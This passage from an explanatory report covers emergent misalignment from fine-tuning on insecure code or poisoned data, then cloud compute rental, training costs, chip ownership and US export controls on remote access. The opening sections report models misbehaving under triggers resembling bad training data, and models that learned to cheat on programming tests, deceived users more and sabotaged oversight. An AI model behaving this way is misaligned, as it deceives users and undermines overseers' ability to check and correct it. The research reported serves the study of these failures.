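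The last row is less reassuring than it looks. When Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4o to write its answers in the form of Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on data that was only 20% insecure code. The good examples had taught it to behave well in ordinary conversation, but not in settings that resembled the bad examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes contained poison, always in fish dishes. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

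Further training on correct data quickly repairs most of the damage. Wang and colleagues gave a model trained on insecure code fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which brought its misaligned answers down to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice brought them down to 0.5%. But ordinary tests can overstate the repair. After 10,000 good examples, Dubiński and colleagues' model was almost perfect on ordinary questions but about ten times as likely to misbehave when asked to answer in the form of code. Only 0.41% of those coded answers were misaligned.

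### Would ordinary labelling errors do the same?

Most of these experiments used thousands of wrong answers of one kind, produced by a model that researchers had told to be wrong. Ordinary annotators make different mistakes in different directions, and most of their answers are right. Their mistakes also rarely look malicious, and the experiment with code for a class suggests that this matters. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

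The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues' 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two. The effect usually appeared late in training, so stopping earlier avoided it in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates depend on the judge and its threshold, and that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability.

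However, small models may be a poor guide to commercial ones, because Schreiber and Goldstein's two affected models were among the largest they tested, with more than 200 billion weights. Scattering errors across topics may not make them less harmful. In the one model tested in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a fixed amount of bad data did more harm when it covered more topics.

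Ordinary mistakes in the data are thus unlikely to make a chatbot malicious, but consistent grading mistakes could still do harm that is harder to see. Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real programming problems. The models showed no misalignment on the main test, but deceived users more often and were more likely to sabotage oversight. This can happen without anyone writing malicious answers, because a test that is too lenient, like some in SWE-Bench Pro, also rewards programs that pass without working correctly.

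## How is computing power rented, what does it cost and who owns it?

A developer can reuse the web pages and labels it has collected for the next model, but it has to pay for computing time again with every training run. Few developers own enough chips for a large run, so most rent them.

### Making thousands of chips work together

Customers usually rent virtual machines, each of which is all or part of a physical computer that software presents as a complete one. Amazon, for instance, rents machines with one or eight H100s. An engineer can start one over the internet, log in and install programs as on any other computer.

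A model with 70 billion weights is too big for one chip. Training commonly takes up about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for its latest correction, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages of past corrections. That makes

70 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes

and an H100 holds 80. The model therefore needs at least 14 chips, and more once the intermediate results of the calculation are included.

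Engineers might spread a model over four machines with eight chips each. Each machine holds a block of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. Inside a machine, the eight chips share every matrix multiplication and constantly exchange partial results. To train faster, the engineers might run, say, 128 copies of this arrangement, using 4,096 chips in total, and give each copy different text. After every round, the chips average the corrections from all the copies, which keeps the copies identical.

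The averaging needs very fast links because the corrections for 70 billion weights come to 140 gigabytes. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5e instances are generally available via EC2 Capacity Blocks* (2024) describes an eight-chip machine with up to 3,200 gigabits per second of networking, enough to send 140 gigabytes in about a third of a second. A 10-gigabit internet connection would take nearly two minutes. If each round covers 8 million tokens, 4,096 H100s need only about two seconds for the calculation, so with the slower connection they would spend almost all their time waiting. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, Amazon automatically places machines reserved for training close together.

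With so many chips, some will break during the run, and one broken chip can stop all the others. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that training of its largest model on up to 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Engineers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and running averages from which the run can resume.

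Frequent checkpoints protect more work but take more time. Suppose a save takes d minutes, failures come every M minutes on average, and the software saves every T minutes. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share of the run that is wasted is about

d / T + T / (2M)

which is smallest when T = √(2dM). If 4,096 chips fail a quarter as often as Meta's 16,384, M is about 740 minutes. With one-minute saves, the best interval is then just under 40 minutes, and the waste is about 5%, plus the time needed to restart.

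### On demand, interruptible or reserved

On-demand customers pay for the time they use and can stop at any time, but they only get a machine if one is free. Interruptible machines, which Amazon calls spot instances, are normally much cheaper because the provider can take them back at short notice. They suit work that divides into independent pieces, such as scoring web pages with a quality classifier, but are a poor choice for a large training run, where losing one machine holds up thousands of chips.

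A reservation guarantees machines for fixed dates. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* explains that Amazon's customers can book machines for periods of one day to several weeks, up to eight weeks ahead, and pay in advance.

These distinctions blur when chips are scarce. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Reserving the same chip cost less, at $12.36 an hour, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which lists that price as in force until October 2026. SemiAnalysis also asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers had none left. The firm arranges some rentals and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in the market, but rising prices elsewhere support its account.

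Most rental by value is under longer contracts. Smaller AI companies typically sign for one to three years. The largest labs sign for four or five years and rent whole clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts or more. SemiAnalysis equates 50 to 100 megawatts to roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These labs often rent the machines without a virtualization layer and help choose the storage and networking. The provider can use such a contract to borrow the money to buy the chips.

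Anthropic has promised to pay three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion, even if it leaves some of the capacity idle, according to an amended prospectus for its 2026 share sale reported in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion. Published totals for all its suppliers differ widely. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, based on an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, gives at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. MarketWatch put the total at up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that this figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

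### What one training run costs

Suppose a company wants to train the model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, it needs

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 running at 40% of its peak does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The run therefore takes about 4.4 million H100-hours (one chip working for one hour is one H100-hour). The 4,096 chips would finish in about 45 days, while a small team with 256 would need almost two years.

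The price of an H100-hour depends on the provider and the contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals with the median of 36 advertised prices. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the rate at Nebius, one of the newer cloud companies. For Amazon, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the reservation price, and Holori's *AWS p5.4xlarge Price* the on-demand price. With SemiAnalysis's figure for one-year contracts, this gives the following costs:

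| Type of rental | Price per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $10.3 million |
| Completed rentals at newer cloud companies, October 2026 | $2.74 | $12.0 million |
| Median advertised on-demand price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $15.4 million |
| Nebius, on demand, from October 2026 | $4.50 | $19.7 million |
| Amazon, reserved, October 2026 | $5.97 | $26.1 million |
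| Amazon, on demand, April 2026 | $6.88 | $30.1 million |

A newcomer who wants thousands of linked chips for six weeks may not be able to get the lower prices. A one-year contract for 4,096 chips would cost about $84 million at $2.35 an hour per chip, and the company would have to find another use for the chips after the six-week run.

Actual training runs also tend to take longer than the formula predicts. Meta reported 6.4 million H100-hours for its 2024 Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, trained on slightly more than 15 trillion tokens. This means the chips ran at about 27% of peak speed instead of 40%, which raises the cost at $2.74 an hour to $17.5 million. Neither cost estimate includes salaries, data, post-training or failed experiments.

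This is still tiny next to a frontier lab's budget. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). At that rate, $12 million would last about six hours. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Such budgets pay for far more than one training run, however. Anthropic spent less than a third of its total on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and internal use of its models.

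A computer chip normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, but the H100, on sale since 2022, became more expensive in 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that Ornn, a company that trades computing time, put the price at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month. The index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October. The two figures come from different transactions, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that prices fell.

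Better price information may help small customers bargain. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy announced daily reference prices for renting four Nvidia chips. Two large exchange operators also plan futures contracts, which would let a start-up protect itself against higher prices next year without signing a long lease. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that regulators hadn't yet approved these contracts. It also questions whether computing time is standardised enough to trade like a metal, since chips quickly become obsolete.

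### Who owns the chips and who uses them?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, about a quarter of the world total, largely because of its own TPU chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides chip makers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It lists several weaknesses in this method. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, and they count chips when their makers record the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. They also credit some data centres to one company although outside investors own part of them. They compare chips by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which favours some designs. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the errors would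 have to be very large to change the finding that a few companies own most of the chips.

These figures say nothing about who uses the chips. When a lab rents from Amazon, Epoch AI counts the chips as Amazon's. The group published separate estimates of use in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover research, training and serving customers at five labs in December 2025:

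| Lab | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Owned by Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Owned by Meta, some rented |
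| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

OpenAI's figure is based on the electric power that the company disclosed for its data centres. If OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings and not just of the computing equipment, the true figure could be up to 30% lower. The figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab depend on how much computing power their parent companies use for other purposes. Google assigns about half of its computing power to its cloud business, and Google and Meta both use a great deal to choose which advertisements and posts to show.

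Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) concluded that these five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but this depends on how many chips were running. The later estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI assumed were running, but 51% of the 12 million it considered possible if installation took longer.

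The figures for ownership and use cover different groups of five companies, with only Google and Meta in both. The hyperscalers can own 71% while the leading labs use less than half because the hyperscalers also run advertising systems and rent to thousands of other customers, including smaller AI companies.

The labs' share may not stay low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the running total at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share after t years would be

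20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 84% in five. The group offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Other users would probably not give up their chips so easily, and chip factories may be unable to support such growth.

### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

The user of a data centre can change quickly while its owner stays the same, as happened at Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built the site for its own models, and Musk's SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. In May, Anthropic rented the entire site, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at a rate of eightyfold a year, which left it badly short of chips. xAI continued to work at its newer site, Colossus 2. A table of owners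 would still list Colossus 1's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents under SpaceX, although a direct competitor of xAI now uses them.

SpaceX disclosed the terms in its prospectus. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that the contracts covered about 325,000 GPUs at the two sites for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is about $5.30 per GPU-hour, which is little discount for renting in bulk, although some of the chips were newer than the H100. Anthropic kept the rights to its models and data. After the first three months, either side could end the contracts with 90 days' notice.

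The companies later enlarged the deal. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that it could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. But much of that money may never be paid. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* reports that Anthropic's executives told analysts in November 2026 that the lease wouldn't run beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably rent more. The short notice period is a risk for both companies, since Anthropic could lose its chips and SpaceX could lose its largest tenant.

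Anthropic is also trying to depend less on cloud companies. It plans to lease chips directly and put them in data centres that partners run for it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarises a Fortune article. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years. This would give Anthropic more control over the machines it uses, but it would still not own most of them.

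### When the supplier is also an investor and a rival

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its Claude models to their own customers and develop competing models. Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they cut its computing power or charged more for it. Chip makers make similar deals. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity that both companies expect to be worth more than $20 billion.

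Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, and the lab agrees to spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers. The lab can use chips it couldn't otherwise afford. The cloud company gets shares and a customer, and rival providers lose the chance to compete for the $3 billion. The deal also makes it hard to judge independent demand from the cloud company's sales, since some of the revenue comes from its own investment.

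The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a staff report on such deals in January 2025. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. The staff found that the investors received shares of revenue, some rights to be consulted and some exclusivity, and that the labs had to spend a large part of the money on the investors' cloud services. They warned that the deals could make it harder for labs to switch provider, limit other developers' access to chips and talent, and give the cloud companies confidential information about competitors. The report didn't find that anyone had broken the law, and it ordered no changes.

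An inquiry group at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in the wider cloud market wasn't working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on rented computing infrastructure, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The group blamed technical differences between clouds, the fees for moving data out of them, and the terms on which Microsoft licenses its software to customers of other clouds. It recommended that the CMA consider early in 2026 whether to investigate Amazon and Microsoft under a newer law that allows it to set rules for individual companies, but imposed no remedies itself. The CMA had also reviewed the AI partnerships as possible mergers and opened no in-depth investigation into any of them.

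The labs have become less dependent on single suppliers, mostly for commercial reasons. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft alone, signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Using several suppliers weakens the FTC staff's concern about exclusivity, at least for labs with billions to spend. It does less to reduce the concentration of ownership, because the new suppliers are mostly other hyperscalers, and it doesn't help a small company that has built its software around one provider's services.

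### One fault, many services

Concentration also means that one company's mistake can interrupt many services at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the software that manages internet addresses at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia erased the address of a database service, so programs could no longer find the database. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity were among the many services that failed. Amazon repaired the address within three hours, but some customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for about 14 hours. Nine days later, a faulty settings change at Microsoft disrupted its cloud, along with airlines and shops that use it.

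Renting from a second provider protects against outages only if that provider has spare chips ready and the two setups don't depend on the same outside service. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude both became unavailable to many users, although their developers rent from different cloud companies. Both relied on Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their traffic. An oversized settings file had crashed Cloudflare's software.

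Such failures matter less for training, which can resume from the last checkpoint a few hours later, than for running a service. A hospital or call centre that relies on a chatbot has to manage without it until the service returns.

### Universities and countries without AI data centres

A research grant rarely covers a $12 million training run, so academics mostly work with smaller models or with models that companies have already trained. Careful engineering helps somewhat. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues retrained a model with a billion weights in 18 days on four GPUs. The original run took three days on 64 GPUs, so they used little more than a third as much GPU time. But that model has one seventieth as many weights as the one in the example above, and it was trained on much less data.

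Researchers can also use public supercomputers. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. It could finish the example run in about 33 days if no one else used it. The United States has a pilot programme that gives researchers free computing time, much of it donated by companies. Such schemes are useful for testing ideas and examining models, but they don't let a university repeat a frontier lab's work, which involves many large experiments besides the final run.

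The differences between countries are even greater. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Developers elsewhere can still rent across borders, and for training it matters little how far away the chips are. AWS doesn't charge more in poorer regions either. Under the price list that applied until October 2026, it charged $4.72 an hour to reserve an H100 in Mumbai, Jakarta or São Paulo, 9% less than in the United States. But the list included no African location.

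Computing power with a low dollar price can still be expensive for a university in Nairobi, whose income is in Kenyan shillings. Distance from the data centre also slows services that have to respond at once, and a hospital may be unable to send patients' records abroad. A country without its own data centres depends on foreign companies being willing to supply it and on their governments allowing them to.

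### New providers, other chips and training across sites

Newer cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, often called neoclouds, could weaken the hyperscalers' position by competing on price. Nebius charges $4.50 for an on-demand H100, while Amazon charges $6.88. But neoclouds aren't always independent competitors. Microsoft rents capacity from them and passes it on to its own customers, and SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the capacity to a lab. The hyperscalers' share of computing power also rose in the two years when neoclouds were growing fast.

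SpaceX may be a more serious challenger. Even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, rents from it, for $920 million a month. In November 2026, SpaceX cut its prices for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Musk said that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large ones built for training. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, competition is helping small customers more than those training large models. Epoch AI's ownership figures end in 2025, so they don't reflect SpaceX's expansion.

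Chips from other makers reduce dependence on Nvidia, but they don't necessarily spread ownership, because the two most important alternatives, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, belong to hyperscalers. Anthropic's plan to lease chips directly could change this a little. Nvidia is still the usual choice among researchers, judging by Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts mentions of chips in published papers.

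A third possibility is to train one model at several smaller sites instead of one giant data centre. This is difficult because the sites normally have to average their corrections after every round. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each site train its own copy for about 500 rounds before combining the results. In the example above, 500 rounds of two seconds take about 17 minutes, so a two-minute exchange over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection would add only about 11% to the training time. Small models trained this way did about as well as models trained in the usual way.

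In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. Training the 70-billion-weight example takes 105 times as much computation, and frontier models need far more than that.

Even experienced companies find it difficult to combine separate sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that, before renting out Colossus 1, SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Google, by contrast, trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres in 2023, using its own chips and its own network between the sites. So far, training across sites has been most useful to a company that already owned many of them.

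## Can cloud providers and governments control who trains powerful models?

A large training run needs thousands of linked chips for weeks, and the company that owns the chips knows who is paying for them. Some researchers have therefore proposed that governments regulate AI partly through cloud providers, as they already regulate money transfers partly through banks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested starting with know-your-customer checks, which banks use to identify clients. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. The US government had restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent them.

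### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would check only customers whose computing exceeds a set number of operations. It could estimate a customer's usage from the chip-hours on the bill. The provider would verify these customers' identities, keep records, look for signs of fraud and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could then order the provider to refuse them service. Every customer would have to be a genuine legal entity, partly to prevent AI systems from renting computing power on their own.

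Egan and Heim considered rented chips easier to control than sold ones. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't recall it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider always knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. They therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, expecting that American providers would lose business and China would focus on its own technology. They preferred to monitor use and deny only large amounts of computing power, and only to companies of particular concern.

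*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond identity checks and proposes four roles for cloud providers. It compares them to airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. A cloud provider would secure its data centres to prevent the theft of model weights. It would also record how much computing power each customer uses, which could later help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer. It would verify customers' identities and some of what they report about their models, and enforce the rules by denying computing power to developers who break them. Providers can secure buildings and keep records with little judgement about their customers, but enforcement only works if a government has decided who may train what.

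### What a provider can and can't see

Suppose a customer trains the model with 70 billion weights on 4,096 H100s for 45 days. The provider knows who is paying, how many chips they are using and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic without opening any files. During training, the chips exchange corrections after every round, so most of the traffic stays inside the cluster and repeats the same pattern for weeks. When chips serve a chatbot, requests arrive from outside and the load varies with the time of day as users come and go. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to recognise a large training run from billing records and basic technical data.

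It is harder to tell exactly how much computation the run used. The customer's bill shows about 4.4 million chip-hours, and an H100 at its peak does 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the most the run can have used is

4.4 × 10⁶ × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

At 40% of peak speed, the training run used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with about 1.6 × 10²⁵ at full speed. This difference could decide whether a law applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider couldn't tell from the bill alone whether the model exceeded that threshold. It would have to measure how busy the chips were or take the customer's word for it.

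The provider also can't tell what the model is learning. The same chips, running for the same time with nearly the same traffic, could train a model on chemistry papers or on cycling forums. The provider can't confirm that the developer ran a particular safety test either, unless it reads the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope confidential computing will eventually help. In this technique, the processor keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory and can issue a signed statement of which program it ran. A developer could then prove, without showing anyone the model, that it had run a test, but not that the test was any good.

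Customers who want to avoid the checks can lie about who they are, split their work among providers or try to disguise it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that no method for recognising training runs is yet robust against deception. Egan and Heim want providers to share information, since each one sees only its own part of a customer's computing. They add that the government would first have to explain how competitors can do this without breaking competition law.

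### From an executive order to export controls

President Joe Biden put part of this programme into effect in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It required companies to report to the government when they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers, since a dangerous model could just as well come from an American company. The department published draft rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

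Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, was working on rules for the chips themselves. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let vetted data centres abroad import advanced chips more easily. Its broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country, and to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

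BIS published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before Biden left office. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Companies and allied governments protested, and that May BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally withdrew the vetting scheme for data centres and most of the rule in November 2026.

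Meanwhile, BIS made smaller changes. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews licence applications for certain chips sold to China, and included customer checks against unauthorised remote access. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need a licence to receive advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Neither change clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else had bought.

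### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS issued a rule to close this gap, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which calls AI "super intelligence". The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

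The rule regulates cloud services indirectly, by controlling chip shipments. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

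The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

The count is lower for faster chips, about 330 for Nvidia's B200s. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need about eight months to train the model with 70 billion weights. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would take them more than ten years. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough computing power at any one site to run experiments and train modest models, but too little to train a flagship model on a competitive schedule.

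Chips spread over several buildings count together towards the threshold if the sites' networks let them share work and copy data as a single system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is less clear whether an operator has to add up the computing power of unrelated customers. If so, one Chinese customer with 500 H100s and another with 300 would together put the data centre over the limit.

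The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts giving restricted companies more than the permitted amount, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips stay in the same room under the same operator. Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount when the rule appeared must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the rule doesn't define "significant". BIS decides each application on its merits.

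Most of the daily work will be checking customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, and whether restricted companies or persons directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain this, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. According to National Law Review (2026), suppliers must also keep records of these checks and warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence.

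Checking the direct customer isn't always enough. Suppose a company in Singapore rents chips in Malaysia and uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing. The Singaporean company isn't restricted, but the computing power still counts because it benefits a company that is. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers supplying models to restricted companies. Read literally, the rule could include selling a Chinese company access to a finished chatbot.

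Restricted companies may rent more than the threshold for only one use, commercial recommender systems, and only if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank or suggest items such as products and posts. A Chinese shopping site, for example, could keep using chips in Malaysia to choose which shoes to show its customers. The exemption doesn't cover systems that also do anything else or that generate new content.

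Under an additional restriction, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever their customers are, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up with forbidden users. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

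### Does BIS have the authority?

According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise the opposite, telling companies that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export regulations because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its powers to cloud access, but Congress hadn't done so when BIS issued the rule. A company that challenges the rule in court can therefore ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power.

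BIS can argue that it is regulating chips, which it clearly has the authority to do, and that export licences have long depended on what a buyer does with the goods. This argument seems stronger for new shipments than for chips already installed. A court may find it hard to accept that a data centre "transfers" a chip by taking on a new customer when the chip hasn't moved or changed hands.

BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule that requires a licence for chips exported "for" a restricted company. It now says the rule has always covered cases where such a company would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that violated the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster say such claims about past deals are open to challenge. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice about cloud services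 may now have to decide whether to report conduct it believed was legal.

Despite these doubts, the rule can still hurt companies while it is in force. A data centre that depends on Nvidia chips risks losing future supplies if it ignores BIS, and few companies would want to take that risk to test the law. The rule also has support in Congress. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step.

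### Companies that own their chips

The rule and customer checks do little about companies that train models on their own chips. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI mostly used chips owned by their own companies at the end of 2025, so three of the five leading labs had no outside provider that could report on most of their training. Egan and Heim suggested that the scheme might include such companies, but left the details to further research. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal. But a company that keeps records on itself isn't an independent intermediary, so the government would need inspectors or another way to check its reports.

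Even a separate provider may be reluctant to act against an important customer. SpaceX would lose more than a billion dollars a month if it cut off Anthropic, and Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. Providers therefore have more reason to refuse a small, unknown company than to refuse the developers most likely to train a dangerous model. A legal duty with serious penalties could change this, but the November 2026 rule creates no such duty for American developers, because it is based on where a company has its headquarters rather than on what its model might be able to do.

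### Privacy

Records of computing use could reveal a lot about a developer to its competitors, because the cloud providers who would keep these records often develop models too. For example, a sudden order for thousands of chips suggests that a new model is on the way. Heim and colleagues propose to limit this risk by relying mainly on information that providers already collect for billing and maintenance. They also expect foreign governments to be concerned, because an American provider might have to tell the US government about customers abroad, including public bodies.

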